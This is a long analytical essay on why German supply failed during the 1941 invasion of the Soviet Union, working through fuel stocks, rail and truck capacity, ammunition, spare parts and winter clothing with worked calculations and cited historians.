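| Fuel | Stock, end of 1940 | Produced in 1941 | Used in 1941 | Stock, end of 1941 | Months of use left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation fuel | 613 | 910 | 1,274 | 254 | 2.4 |
| Petrol | 599 | 2,284 | 2,504 | 379 | 1.8 |
| Diesel | 296 | 1,726 | 1,856 | 164 | 1.1 |
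| Total | 1,508 | 4,920 | 5,634 | 797 | 1.7 |

Germany used about 470,000 tonnes of these fuels a month and ended the year with little more than half its opening stock. The production column must include imports, because opening stock plus production minus use almost exactly equals closing stock.

The invasion probably caused much of this decline. Stocks of the three fuels fell by 711,000 tonnes over the year. If Soviet oil deliveries had continued at the April rate, they would have brought more than 500,000 tonnes by the end of December, although some of that would have been other products.

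Soviet aircraft also attacked the Romanian oil supply. On 13 July, six bombers destroyed 11 storage tanks at the Ploesti refineries and put a distillation plant out of action for a long time. The raids continued until late September without stopping the flow, but they worried Hitler. He wanted to capture the Crimea partly because Soviet bombers could reach Ploesti from there.

### What the planners forecast

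German planners first estimated that the campaign would need 65,000 barrels of fuel a day. As the invasion approached, they raised this to 110,000 barrels for the army alone, and another 50,000 for the air force. The army's daily fuel would have weighed about 13,000 tonnes and filled 39 trains at 335 tonnes each, more than half of the 72 trains a day in the supply plan.

Even on optimistic assumptions, the Germans expected to have only enough fuel for 60 days of sustained attack, from 22 June to about 21 August. Heinz Guderian, who commanded Second Panzer Group, later recalled that the high command dreamed of beating the Red Army in eight or ten weeks. The fuel would last about that long, leaving almost nothing if the Red Army was still fighting in September.

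### The fuel unit and one panzer division

German supply officers counted fuel in consumption units (*Verbrauchssätze*), each enough to move every vehicle in a formation 100 km. A unit's weight varied from one formation to another, but any division with two units left could drive 200 km.

Panzer divisions went into the invasion with an average of 160 tanks. Suppose one also has 2,000 trucks and cars that burn 30 litres per 100 km on average, which is an assumed figure. Goralski and Freeburg give two gallons a mile for a tank, or 470 litres per 100 km. This seems high for road driving, because a Panzer III, a common medium tank, could drive about 150 km on a road with its 320 litres, or 210 litres per 100 km. With the lower rate, one unit for the division weighs

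(160 × 210 + 2,000 × 30) × 0.75 kg = about 70 tonnes.

The next table gives the division's needs for an advance of 400 km, roughly the distance from Smolensk to Moscow.

| Fuel burned by each tank | One unit (100 km) | 400 km at the planned rate | 400 km at double the planned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 litres per 100 km | 70 t | 281 t | 562 t |
| 470 litres per 100 km | 101 t | 406 t | 811 t |

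The last column matters because panzer forces burned twice as much petrol in the Soviet Union as planners had estimated. Only 3 per cent of Soviet roads had a hard surface. On soft ground, wheels and tracks sink in, so the engine has to work harder and the driver stays in low gear. Vehicles also drove further than the map distance to get around swamps, broken bridges and bad stretches of road. These two effects multiply, so a vehicle that burns 40 per cent more per kilometre and drives 40 per cent further uses almost twice as much fuel to reach the same place. At that rate, one unit of fuel would take the division only about 50 km closer to Moscow.

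Trucks and cars used most of the army's fuel. At the higher rate, all 3,580 tanks in the invasion burned about 1,300 tonnes to drive 100 km. Half a million trucks and cars burned about 11,000 tonnes over the same distance. Leaving some tanks behind would therefore have saved little fuel unless the trucks that served them also stayed behind.

Goralski and Freeburg blame part of the fuel shortage on Hitler's changes of objective, which sent panzer units back and forth along the front. The largest of these moves probably used less fuel than this suggests. The U.S. Army staff history says that Second Panzer Group had to drive 400 miles (640 km) to rejoin Army Group Centre after turning south. Even at double the planned consumption, its five panzer divisions would have burned between 13 and 19 trainloads of fuel on the way, at a time when the whole eastern front was receiving 22 a day. Fighting,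 motorised infantry and supply trucks would add to the total, but the wear on the vehicles was probably a bigger problem than the fuel they used.

### Why captured fuel helped little

The German army captured large amounts of fuel in 1940. Time's *Hitler Missed the Tanker*, a wartime article, estimates that the army burned 12 million barrels between the attack on Poland and the fall of France, and captured 20 million in France and the Low Countries. The 20 million figure may be too high, but Germany's stocks of the three main fuels rose by more than half during 1940. Some generals expected to capture large stocks in the Soviet Union too.

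German vehicles could not use Soviet petrol untreated because its octane rating was too low. The rating measures how much petrol vapour can be compressed before it ignites too early. Early ignition, or knocking, reduces power and can damage the engine. Adding benzol, a by-product of making coke from coal, raises the rating. Germany produced about 400,000 tonnes of benzol a year, according to Krammer, but industry also needed it for explosives, aviation fuel and solvents. The planners knew about the problem and had stockpiled benzol, but could not supply it regularly to units at the front. Captured petrol therefore reduced the need for fuel deliveries only if a train or truck brought benzol to mix into it.

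The newest Soviet tanks, the T-34 and the heavy KV, ran on diesel, which German tanks could not use. Most of the older ones ran on petrol, though Goralski and Freeburg write that virtually all Soviet tanks used diesel.

The army also sent a small unit of petroleum experts to restart the oil wells and refinery in eastern Galicia. Soviet workers had damaged the equipment too badly for the unit to repair, so civilian oil companies had to take over.

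### Fuel deliveries against need

By early September, the army had used up its fuel stocks in the east and was sending each new shipment straight to the front. Army Group South sometimes had to delay operations. According to the U.S. Army history, planners calculated that to attack Moscow, the army needed the number of fuel trains arriving each day to rise from 22 to 27 from 17 September and to 29 from 3 October. According to the CIA, Halder complained in his diary on 26 September that the armies would get only 26 of the 30 trains a day they needed. At 335 tonnes a train, they would be short by 1,340 tonnes a day, or 13 per cent.

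Actual deliveries may have been lower, since Halder was writing about trains the armies were due to get. Bilić claims in *(III) Typhoon*, a blog post without references, that deliveries never reached 27 trains a day in the second half of September and seldom reached 20. If 20 trains arrived, the armies were short by a third. Goralski and Freeburg report that the army expected 720,000 barrels during October. That is only about eight trainloads a day, so the figure probably covers just part of the front.

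The U.S. Army history calls the fuel shortage serious everywhere except in Army Group North, which suggests that transport was the main problem. If Germany had run out of petrol, Army Group North should have been short too. Army Group North also received supplies by sea, while Army Group South had to get its supplies across the Dnieper, where all the railway bridges were down. But Army Group North had fewer tanks, so it also needed less fuel.

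The air force had delivery problems much sooner. On 5 July its VIII Air Corps cut back support for the army because it lacked aviation fuel. Germany had started the year with 613,000 tonnes of this fuel and still had 254,000 at the end, so it must have had plenty in July. By mid-September, the air fleet in the south was flying as few as ten bombing missions on some days, compared with hundreds the month before.

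Air transport could not fill the gap. The German high command reported in November that aircraft had flown 40,000 tonnes of supplies to the east during the first four months. Goralski and Freeburg calculate that this would have met the army's needs for 16 hours, but they assume a demand of 60,000 tonnes a day, which seems too high. At Davie's figure of 32,000 tonnes a day, the same cargo would have lasted 30 hours.

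### Why defending used so much ammunition

By Halder's count, the armies fired 23 trainloads of ammunition, or about 7,600 tonnes, a day in the first half of August. Some of it must have come from dumps the armies had already filled, but trains had to replace it.

Army Group Centre was mostly defending that month. In a fast advance, a division's guns spend much of the day being towed by horses or tractors, and the crews cannot fire them. Once the division stops, its guns are in position day and night, and the crews fire at attacking infantry, enemy batteries and places where troops may be assembling. A division that holds too wide a front also relies on artillery to cover the gaps between its infantry. Because the attacker chooses when to fight, the defenders cannot delay the fighting until they have built up their ammunition.

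The American analysts of 1942 expected fuel and ammunition needs to move in opposite directions. They allowed an infantry division 460 short tons of ammunition and 75 of fuel a day during a major push, but 1,145 of ammunition and 50 of fuel a day in heavy fighting. Their ammunition figures were several times too high, but the pattern is believable. A halted army saves fuel but uses more ammunition, so halting does not necessarily let it build up supplies.

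The fighting also lasted longer than the Germans had planned. In a diary entry for 11 August that Megargee quotes, Halder wrote that the army had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. The new divisions were often badly equipped and led, but the Germans still had to use ammunition to stop them.

Every ammunition train took the place of a train that could have carried other supplies. A 335-tonne load of petrol could take the example panzer division between 165 and 240 km on Soviet roads, and the same weight of food could feed about 300,000 soldiers for a day. At the end of July, at most 40 trains a day were arriving, and on 7 August Halder noted that the armies needed 58. With 23 of 40 trains carrying ammunition, only 17 were left for everything else, fewer than the 22 fuel trains that arrived each day in early September.

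The German army's problem with ammunition in the summer of 1941 was too few trains to deliver it. The sources contain no report of a general shortage in German depots that summer. Megargee judges that Germany had barely enough munitions even for a short campaign, so a longer one might have caused a stock shortage. But according to the U.S. Army history, in September Army Group North ran short only around Leningrad, and Army Group Centre could issue fairly adequate amounts to its leading divisions.

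### Spare parts and engines

A worn-out tank could wait a long time for repair because of how the German army organised its workshops. *The battle is fought and decided by the quartermasters before the shooting*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, explains that field workshops did only minor repairs and sent badly damaged tanks to depots in the rear. This worked in Poland and France, where most tanks broke down near a railhead and could soon travel home by train. In the Soviet Union, the depots were too far away. A tank with a ruined engine had to travel to the depot and back on an overloaded railway, unless a new engine came to the field workshop.

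New engines were scarce because factories needed them for new tanks. Factories also gave complete engines priority over spare parts, according to iiab.live's *List of WWII Maybach engines*, a copy of a Wikipedia article about the maker of German tank engines. Pistons used in spare-part kits could not go into new engines, so making more parts would have meant fewer new tanks. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942, later wrote that Hitler never understood why armies needed enough spare parts.

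The army ran short of tyres because Germany lacked rubber, so better rail transport would not have solved the problem. Germany had no reserves of natural rubber left, and its factories made too little synthetic rubber. Before the invasion, it had bought rubber that the Japanese obtained in Malaya and sent across the Soviet Union on the Trans-Siberian Railway. The last trainload crossed into German territory only hours before the attack closed the route. By October, the army was wearing out tyres so fast that it expected to have none left by March.

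### The decision to hold back new tanks

Hitler had agreed to a monthly output of 800 to 1,000 tanks, but lowered the target because of the cost and the shortage of skilled workers. In the six months before the invasion, factories produced an average of 212 a month. Hitler wanted the new tanks to equip new divisions for later campaigns. When he met his commanders on 4 August, he agreed to release a few hundred engines but no new tanks, which made sense only if the war in the east was nearly over.

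The U.S. Army history gives the condition of the tanks in the east on 4 September and the change in two of the figures since 4 August. The August availability figure comes from subtraction.

| | 4 August | 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Available for use | 50% | 47% |
| Under repair | 30% | 23% |
| Disabled | 20% | 30% |

The share of tanks ready for use hardly changed during the month, although the share disabled rose from a fifth to nearly a third. Spare parts had arrived, and some units had time for repairs. But engines were still scarce, and the repaired tanks had already driven so far that the army expected them to break down again soon. Trucks were in a similar state, and many had received only emergency repairs that would last another 200 to 250 miles (320 to 400 km), about the distance from Smolensk to Moscow.

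The army estimated that it could raise the available tanks to 60.5 per cent of their authorised number for the attack on Moscow if it sent every new tank it held. Halder probably used this estimate when he wrote on 11 September that tanks were down by 40 per cent. Only 47 per cent had been available a week earlier, and his figures for trucks and tractors match those in the same report almost exactly.

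The new tanks would have raised availability by 13.5 percentage points. If the percentages refer to the 3,580 tanks in the invasion force, that is about 480 tanks, or ten weeks of production at 212 a month. The invasion had begun ten weeks earlier, so the army may have been holding back almost everything the factories had built since then.

Transport limits cannot explain why these tanks were not at the front. If a train carried 25 tanks, 480 tanks would have filled about 20 trains, a third of an average day's traffic in September. About 820 tanks were under repair. A tank engine weighed roughly a tonne, so new engines for all of them would have filled two or three trains. Halder proposed sending all new tanks and trucks to the east as replacements instead of using them for new divisions. He warned that they would take three to four weeks to arrive, and thought any disadvantage of the plan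 would matter much less than the Moscow offensive bogging down at the start of winter.

### How far better transport would have helped

The German armies' petrol shortage in 1941 was mainly a delivery problem. To supply them with 30 trains a day instead of 26 from 26 September to 5 December, Germany would have had to send about 94,000 more tonnes of fuel. It still had 543,000 tonnes of petrol and diesel at the end of the year. If only 20 trains a day arrived, as Bilić claims for late September, the shortfall was about 235,000 tonnes. Germany had that much too, but using it would have reduced its stocks to less than a month's consumption.

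Not all of that stock could be sent, because refineries, railways and other users always need some fuel on hand. Bilić also reports that Wagner told Halder some fuel trains did not run because the depots were empty. Those depots may have been empty while Germany still had fuel elsewhere, so the report is a reason for caution but does not show that Germany as a whole had run out.

Better railways would have brought the armies more fuel and ammunition that autumn, but they would also have used up the oil reserve sooner. The armies in the east needed 30 trainloads of fuel a day, or about 300,000 tonnes a month, while all of Germany used an average of 363,000 tonnes of petrol and diesel a month. The trains may have carried some air force fuel, but Germany still could not have supplied that much for long. Hayward's *Too Little, Too Late* describes Germany's oil reserves as severely depleted even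 before the offensive ended in December. Hitler worried that his forces would soon run out of fuel, and this helped shape his strategy for 1942, when he sent his armies towards the Caucasus oilfields.

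## From the halt at Smolensk to the halt before Moscow

Army Group Centre took Smolensk, about two-thirds of the way to Moscow, on 16 July 1941, less than four weeks after crossing the border. It then needed twenty weeks to cover most of the remaining distance. At Smolensk, too few trains arrived for it to fight and build up stocks at the same time. In October its trucks got stuck in the mud. By late November more trains were coming, but the army group had lost so many trucks, tanks and men that it could make little use of what they brought.

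The next table gives its position at four moments. The distances are estimates from the map, and the strength figures cover all the German armies in the east.

| Time in 1941 | Railhead | Distance to the front | Trains arriving a day | Trains needed a day | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of August: halt at Smolensk | Orsha | 170 km | 23 | 24 in the plan, 30 in a later account | 50% of tanks available |
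| Early September: turn to Kiev | Smolensk | 50 km east of the city, up to 500 km to the south | 29 | 24 in the plan | 47% of tanks available |
| Early November: after the mud | Smolensk | 340 km | 16 | 32 | 136 divisions worth 83 full ones |
| Late November: last advance | Smolensk and Gomel | 370 km from Smolensk | 31, of which 24 or 25 got that far | 32 | About half the original combat strength |

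### The halt around Smolensk

On 3 July, Halder wrote that Germany had probably won the campaign in less than fourteen days. A week later the panzer groups attacked across the Dnieper and the Dvina. One of Guderian's corps covered 130 km in six days and took Smolensk, while other German tanks reached Yartsevo, 50 km to the north-east.

The Soviet high command, the Stavka, had expected to fight on this line. It took twenty divisions from its reserve armies and sent them against both sides of the German spearhead, according to ibiblio's *The Blitzkrieg*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the campaign. The Germans eliminated the pocket east of Smolensk on 5 August, but Soviet attacks on the army group continued into September.

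German defensive methods used a lot of shells in these battles. The army's defensive doctrine, which *Standing Fast* (Wray, 1986) traces to the winter of 1916–17, relied on firepower to save men. A few men held the forward positions, most of the troops stood further back, and guns wore the attackers down until reserves could counter-attack.

Halder's diary gives an average of about 23 trains a day for the army group from 6 to 15 August, close to the planned 24. Weapons and Warfare reports that the army group needed 30 a day before the turn south and received 18 at best. The diary is the better source, but 18 may be right for late July, since Gercke had guaranteed only 14 in mid-July.

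A rough calculation shows why 23 trains left almost nothing for stocks. The three army groups together fired 23 trainloads of ammunition a day in the first half of August. CIA cites a note by Halder that Army Group North was supposed to receive seven or eight of these, which leaves about 15 for the other two. If Army Group Centre fired ten, and if it also needed half of the 22 fuel trains that were reaching the whole front in early September, then

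23 − 10 − 11 = 2 trains a day

remained for food, oats, spare parts and the depots for the next offensive. A halted army burns less fuel, so the true margin was probably a little better. But the armies also had to eat, and Davie concludes in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* that after more than a month's pause the supplies were still insufficient to carry the troops to Moscow.

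The trucks also kept running during the halt. Halder's references to heavy trucks driving all the way from Poland continue until 24 August. Worn engines burn more oil, and on 11 August he noted that vehicles were using lubricating oil at 5 per cent of their fuel consumption, when 2 per cent was normal.

Halder's figures also help to settle how many trucks the army group had. On 15 July he recorded 30,700 tons of heavy truck capacity in running order there, almost exactly matching Stolfi's figure after his deduction for repairs. Planned capacity for the whole front had been 67,240 tonnes, and a quarter of that was out of action by 10 July. Army Group Centre therefore had about three-fifths of the heavy truck capacity still running, far more than an equal share.

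### The turn south to Kiev

Hitler ordered the turn on 21 August, after a month of argument with his generals. Guderian flew to see him two days later but failed to change his mind. On 25 August, Second Army and Guderian's Second Panzer Group started south into Ukraine, while a panzer corps and part of the air support went to Army Group North. Guderian left most of his infantry and one panzer corps behind to cover his rear.

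Guderian's tanks passed Konotop on 10 September. First Panzer Group then struck north from the Dnieper at Kremenchug, and the two forces met on 16 September near Lokhvitsa, some 500 km south of Smolensk. Guderian's supplies may have come from somewhere closer than Smolensk, such as Gomel, which was one of the army group's main bases by November. But even Gomel is about 280 km from Lokhvitsa, the full range of the truck fleet under the planners' assumptions.

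The operation destroyed most of the Soviet Southwest Front (a front was the Soviet equivalent of an army group). A Soviet history quoted by ibiblio puts the front's strength at 677,085 men when the battle began and 150,541 when it ended. But the German trucks running on emergency repairs could run for at most another 400 km, and the drive back to Army Group Centre alone was up to 640 km, so many were likely to break down before Typhoon began or in its first days.

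The railway did not have the capacity to carry the panzer divisions. According to Davie, one division filled 90 trains, so moving it by rail would have used every train Army Group Centre received in three days.

The long pause in the centre also brought the Germans something. Standard-gauge trains reached Smolensk at the end of August, and arrivals rose to 29 a day in early September, six more than in August. If the army group used no more than before, a month of those extra trains gave it

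6 × 30 × 450 = 81,000 tonnes

for its stocks. That sounds like a lot, but it equals only about six days of ordinary deliveries. The Stavka used the same weeks to rebuild its defences west of Moscow, where three fronts had at least 1,250,000 men by the end of September. Whether the army group could have taken Moscow by going straight on in August is a separate dispute.

### Typhoon and the mud

For the attack on Moscow, Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, commander of Army Group Centre, got his own panzer groups back and received a third one from Army Group North. He now had 78 divisions and 1,929,000 men, the largest German field command of the war according to Cambridge Blog. The total included many auxiliaries, and according to the official history, it is doubtful that his fighting troops had much more than numerical equality. The German army had already lost 185,000 dead in the east.

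The main attack began on 2 October in dry, sunny weather. Within a week the panzer groups had encircled six Soviet armies west of Vyazma and were closing in on three more near Bryansk. According to ibiblio, the pockets in the forests around Bryansk held out longer and kept some troops of Second Army and Second Panzer Group there until about 20 October. Fourth Panzer Group had passed Mozhaysk, about 100 km from Moscow, by 18 October. At the speed of the attack's first days, its tanks would have reached the city in less than two days.

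Snow fell on the night of 6 October. From then on rain and snow alternated, and tanks and trucks churned the roads into ever deeper mud. The leading divisions of the panzer forces were strung out over 40 to 50 km of road, and in places the infantry overtook the tanks. Third Panzer Group considered leaving its tanks behind and continuing with its crews on foot and peasant carts for transport.

The range formula shows what this did to deliveries. Suppose the army group still had all the trucks that were running in July, and each managed 50 km a day. Mozhaysk is about 300 km from Smolensk, so the trucks could deliver

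30,700 × 50 ÷ (2 × 300) = 2,600 tonnes a day,

or less than six trainloads for nearly two million men. The assumed speed may be wrong, but the number of trucks is certainly too high, since many had broken down since July. Trains that ran beyond Smolensk, towards Vyazma, shortened the haul for some of the troops.

Mud also changed the fighting in ways that raised the demand for supplies. In dry weather the Germans had driven around Soviet positions, but now their vehicles could not leave the roads, and one or two T-34 tanks could block a column. The T-34's wide tracks carried it over soft ground, and few German weapons could pierce its armour. To stop the T-34, the Germans had to bring up 88-mm anti-aircraft guns or 10-cm field guns, which were heavy and hard to move through mud. They had to fight for each stretch of road while fuel and shells came up more slowly.

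By the end of October Army Group Centre had almost stopped, with the middle of its line 56 km from Moscow. Stahel puts the length of the army group's whole front at about 800 km. In the south, Second Army was approaching Kursk. Poor roads had slowed its advance more than Soviet troops had.

Army Group South had the same trouble. Weapons and Warfare reports that barely a quarter of the scheduled trains reached the army group's two easternmost railheads during October, and also mentions chaos on the Polish railways further back.

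### How many trains arrived in November

Published figures for Army Group Centre's trains in November differ by a factor of two. Accounts that follow Stahel say the army group received about 16 trains a day and needed at least 32. The CIA article, which draws on Halder's diary, cites a six-day count from the 29 November entry that averages 31 trains a day.

The figure of 16 trains is from early November, when the roads were only beginning to freeze, and the figure of 31 is from the last days of the month. The 16 also seems to come from Halder's diary, which is fairly reliable on this subject. Its average for August agrees almost exactly with the records of the supply base at Minsk and Molodechno, and its figure for early September is about a tenth too low. There is little reason to accept one November entry and reject the other.

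The counts may also cover different stations. On average, six or seven of the 31 daily trains stopped short of Smolensk and Gomel, so only 24 or 25 reached those two bases. If the earlier figure counted only trains that reached the forward bases, the rise during November was from 16 to about 25.

Some recovery is believable. During the mud, trucks could not clear the stations quickly, so loaded wagons would have filled the sidings and held up the trains behind them. Once the roads hardened, the trucks could empty the stations again. This is an inference from how railways work, since the diary figures include no reason for the change.

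Border traffic suggests that the recovery did not last. By Davie's breakdown, 25 per cent of the trains crossing the border took the line through Terespol and 17 per cent the line through Malkinia, both of which led towards Army Group Centre. In the last four weeks of 1941, 47.5 train pairs a day crossed the border, so these shares imply about 20 trains a day on the two lines, of which perhaps 13 were military. The shares may come from later years, and some of the trains that reached Smolensk had probably been loaded at Minsk. Even so, 13 is far below 31, and by then frost was putting the German locomotives out of service.

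The troops may also have received much less than they needed in late November, even with 31 trains against a need for 32, because trucks had to carry the supplies on from the railhead. The trains at Smolensk brought about 11,000 tonnes a day if most of the 25 unloaded there, and the front was 370 km further on. Based on Stolfi's total for July, the army group had 31,800 tonnes of truck capacity left if its losses matched those of the army as a whole, but only 6,800 tonnes of it was in good order. At 200 km a day, those trucks could deliver between 1,800 and 8,600 tonnes a day to the front from Smolensk. Unloading at Vyazma nearly doubled both figures. The trucks could then carry everything the trains brought if all the remaining capacity was usable, but if only the trucks in good order were running, most of it stayed at the station.

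### The Orsha conference

The generals knew about most of this when they decided to attack again. On 7 November Halder sent the chiefs of staff in the east an eleven-page paper and a map with two lines. The line he called the farthest boundary ran from Vologda through Gorky and Stalingrad to the oilfield at Maykop. The minimum boundary passed 260 km east of Moscow. Even to reach the minimum boundary, Army Group Centre would have had to advance more than 300 km, and the trucks would have had to haul supplies about 650 km from Smolensk.

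Halder discussed the paper with the chiefs of staff on 13 November, in his special train at Orsha. The chiefs of all three army groups and seven of the ten armies attended, according to *The Orsha conference* (2015), a chapter of Stahel's book on the battle. Halder presented two options, which were to stop and conserve the army's strength or to use it to do as much damage as possible before winter. He favoured attacking and said that Hitler agreed.

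German casualties had reached 686,000 by 1 November, a fifth of all the men sent east. A third of the motor vehicles were beyond repair, and only a third were fully serviceable. Panzer divisions had 35 per cent of their original tanks. The Army High Command rated the 136 divisions in the east as equivalent to no more than 83 at full strength. The Germans had captured 500 Soviet locomotives and 21,000 wagons, barely a tenth of what they needed, and every further kilometre of advance would add to the strain on the railways.

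The chiefs of staff objected for different reasons:

- Kurt Brennecke, from Army Group North, said that he had no divisions for a drive east unless his troops first eliminated a Soviet army in a pocket west of Leningrad.
- Georg von Sodenstern, from Army Group South, reported that an advance to Maykop would put its only large armoured force out of action for most of 1942. His commander wanted to stop where he was.
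- Kurt von Liebenstein, Guderian's chief of staff, reminded Halder that the army was not fighting in France and that the month was not May.
- Hans von Greiffenberg, from Army Group Centre, disliked Halder's suggestion that it wait about two weeks and gather strength for a deeper thrust.

Greiffenberg's reply is odd, because waiting might have let the trains build up some stocks. Bock, his commander, doubted that the troops could go far but did not want to miss whatever chance remained. He remembered September 1914, when the German army had stopped on the Marne. He could imagine nothing worse than spending the winter 56 km from Moscow while the Red Army kept the city and the half-dozen railways that met there.

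By the evening Halder had postponed the distant objectives of Stalingrad, Gorky and Maykop until the next summer. But the army groups were still to get what they could out of their troops until about mid-December, and Army Group Centre was to increase its pressure on Moscow.

Halder's case for going on was partly about supply. The army could not replace its losses in men in the coming year, and a cut in the supply of motor vehicles would leave it less mobile. The Soviet Union still had enough people and factories to rebuild its forces by the summer of 1942. If Germany's relative strength was going to fall anyway, there was little point in saving it, so Halder wanted to inflict the damage now "so that the troops will not have to pay in blood next year".

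The weak point in the argument was that attacking in November, with worn-out trucks and only a few trains to spare, would use up vehicles the army already knew it could not replace. The argument worked only if the Red Army lost more. Bock and his intelligence staff believed that the Red Army could no longer bring up significant new forces. Stahel, in *The Battle for Moscow*, calls the November plans wildly optimistic and holds the generals responsible for them, with Hitler giving only tacit approval. After the war, many of the same generals blamed Hitler and the turn to Kiev for the failure.

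### The advance on frozen ground

The ground froze in the second week of November, so vehicles could leave the roads again. Third and Fourth Panzer Groups attacked north-west of Moscow from the middle of the month, while Guderian tried to get past Tula in the south. The two forces were to meet behind Moscow and surround it. Hitler had forbidden his troops to enter the city and intended to starve it.

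The frost let the tanks move again, but less freely than in summer. Stahel describes the fighting as a series of frontal assaults in which the panzer forces served mainly as battering rams. Frontal assaults use more shells per kilometre than encirclements do, and the attacker loses more men. The advance also depended partly on the soldiers' will to continue, since many hoped that taking Moscow would end the war or at least give them somewhere warm to live.

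The Red Army made it harder for Bock to find reinforcements elsewhere. According to the next chapter of the official history on ibiblio, Soviet forces near Rostov and Tikhvin, at the two ends of the front, had orders to prepare offensives that would draw German reserves away from the centre. Bock's last spare troops were on the right wing of Fourth Army, west of Moscow. Its commander, Günther von Kluge, kept them out of the attack for a long time, and some historians blame him for its failure. *The Battle for Moscow* rejects this because the wing was too weak to have decided the battle.

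Fourth Army's attack collapsed on 4 December. German troops had reached the outer edge of Moscow but never come close to encircling it.

### Winter clothing and the cold

Many of these soldiers still wore summer uniforms. The chiefs of staff had heard at Orsha that winter clothing was staying in storage because the army could not bring it forward without cutting off other supplies.

The load was not enormous. A greatcoat, boots, gloves and warm underwear might weigh 10 kg, an assumed figure. For the whole army group that gives

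1,929,000 × 10 kg = 19,300 tonnes,

or 43 trains. Clothing fills a wagon long before it reaches the weight limit, so perhaps two or three times as many would have been necessary. At 31 trains a day, this was between one and a half and four days of the army group's traffic, and at 16 a day it was between three and eight days. The railway could have carried the clothing, in other words, but each train of coats took the place of one with fuel or shells. An army that had decided to keep attacking needed the fuel and shells first.

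Planning also played a part. ibiblio's *The Counteroffensive* explains that until the October rains, the high command expected most troops to be home by Christmas, with only some infantry divisions staying to watch what was left of the Red Army. It did prepare for those divisions. On 2 August Halder noted that winter barracks were under construction and would need 255 trains, but nobody had planned to keep nearly two million men fighting in the open in front of Moscow.

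In severe cold, a vehicle's oil thickens and its battery gives less current, so the starter has less power to turn a stiffer engine. Crews can leave their engines idling all night, but this burns petrol. On 7 December some of Third Panzer Group's vehicles would not start, and in others the grease in bearings and gearboxes froze while they were running. The group had already abandoned fifteen tanks, three heavy howitzers, half a dozen anti-aircraft guns and dozens of trucks and cars, more than it would normally have lost in a week of heavy fighting.

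Guns worked poorly in the cold because their grease and recoil fluid thickened, as engine oil does. Heavy guns also froze into the ground, and the troops could not tow them out. At Tikhvin, the cold put four of the Germans' last five tanks there out of action.

During the retreat in the days after 5 December, one of Guderian's corps had 1,500 cases of frostbite, and 350 of those men needed amputations. Most of the detailed reports of damage from cold also date from this retreat. They show the harm cold did to an army without winter equipment, but they cannot explain its slow advance in November.

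### Soviet reserves and supplies

The Red Army was also short of almost everything that autumn. By November the Soviet Union had lost 63 per cent of its coal production capacity and 58 per cent of its steel production capacity. War production probably fell by 60 per cent or more in October, when factories around Moscow and in the Donets Basin were shutting down and moving east. Ball-bearing output dropped by 95 per cent.

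*Managing Shortage* (Davie, 2024) traces part of the ammunition shortage to a decision made before the war. The Red Army had kept its main reserves, including shells and winter uniforms, behind the Volga. In 1940 Lev Mekhlis, the minister for state control, persuaded Stalin to move them to the border so that newly mobilised soldiers could equip themselves there. Khrulev, then the army's chief intendant, argued against the move. By the end of 1941 the Red Army had lost 25,000 wagonloads of ammunition, about 400,000 tonnes. The German armies would have needed more than seven weeks to fire that much at their August rate.

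For the battle of Moscow, the Soviet command had to bring ammunition from the Far East. It rationed supplies strictly at each front and began to build up central stocks under Khrulev's new Main Directorate of the Rear. Food and fodder went to all divisions, but ammunition went only to the fronts that were fighting. The Germans divided supplies roughly equally among their divisions. The Soviet system was only beginning to work in December 1941 and did not reach its final form until mid-1943.

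Soviet supply lines were very long, but almost all of their length was railway. Several railways met in Moscow, close behind the front, and trucks had to cover only the last stretch. On 8 December German aircrews counted 50 trains in each direction between Ryazan and Mikhaylov, south-east of Moscow, where a Soviet army was sending troops into battle straight from the trains. At Tikhvin, 27 trainloads of Soviet troops had arrived in three days.

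The Stavka held some of these new forces back from the defence. It had started to form nine reserve armies on a line far behind Moscow. Stahel writes that five reserve armies stayed out of the battle while the Germans fought towards the city, and that the Stavka would have released them earlier if the Germans had done better. In mid-November Georgi Zhukov, who commanded the front west of Moscow, told Stalin that his troops would hold. They were as exhausted as the Germans, but they had fresh armies behind them.

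### The two armies on 5 December

When the Soviet counter-offensive began, the Red Army had 8.9 million people in uniform, of whom 4.6 million were in the field armies and the Stavka's reserve. Many of its new units were small and poorly trained. In the first days they attacked German positions head-on instead of going around them. Zhukov's headquarters criticised them for this in an order on 9 December.

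German strength is harder to state because Halder gave two different figures. He reported to Hitler that it was 25 per cent below the original level, but according to the CIA article, he had written on 30 November that the armies had fallen to about half their combat strength. The first figure probably counts men, while the second would also reflect losses of weapons, vehicles and experienced infantry, so the second is the better guide to what the divisions could still do.

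Bock had no reserves. Second Army, on his southern wing, held 290 km with seven divisions, one for every 40 km. It depended on a single railhead at Kursk, and Second Panzer Army depended on one at Orel. On 7 December, German radio monitors counted two dozen more Soviet brigades and divisions opposite Bock's army group than they had three weeks earlier.

The railways were one reason reinforcements could not arrive quickly. On 8 December the high command told Bock not to expect replacement battalions before the middle of January, because the trains could not carry them sooner. Two or three fresh divisions from western Europe would take at least a month to arrive. Halder's schedule of 3 December reserved 67 of the 122 daily trains in the east for the Quartermaster General from 15 December, probably to prepare for the winter, and another 13 for troop movements. That left 42 a day to supply all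 three army groups, compared with 59 in September.

Bock instructed his armies to plan a withdrawal of 100 to 150 km, to a line from Rzhev to Kursk. This would have shortened the road haul from Smolensk, but the troops needed weeks to prepare positions there. They would also have had to leave behind in the snow many guns they could not tow and many trucks they could not start, with no replacements on the way.

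## When the offensive culminated and how far supply explains it

Army Group Centre could not hold its line in front of Moscow in December, so by then its attack had passed the culminating point. Historians disagree about whether the campaign failed in mid-August, at the end of October or in the first days of December, partly because they apply different tests.

### Mid-August, late October or early December

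Stahel chooses mid-August because he asks when Germany lost the ability to defeat the Soviet Union in one campaign. His evidence comes mainly from the war diaries of Army Group Centre's two panzer groups, their five corps and their sixteen divisions. HistoryNet's *Operation Typhoon*, a review of one of his later books, quotes a German tank commander as saying that the panzer forces were being "destroyed by winning". Maye's *Winning Battles and Losing the War* (1996), a US Naval War College paper, gives figures consistent with this. After a month of fighting, the army group had lost 20 per cent of its infantry strength and 50 per cent of its armour. During the Smolensk battles, its advance slowed from 30 km a day to 7.

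According to Megargee, the generals expected the campaign to last 11 to 14 weeks, including three weeks in the middle for replenishment, so it would end between 7 and 28 September. The Germans therefore still had time in mid-August, but Stahel argues that the panzer groups were already too weak to finish the war on anything like that schedule.

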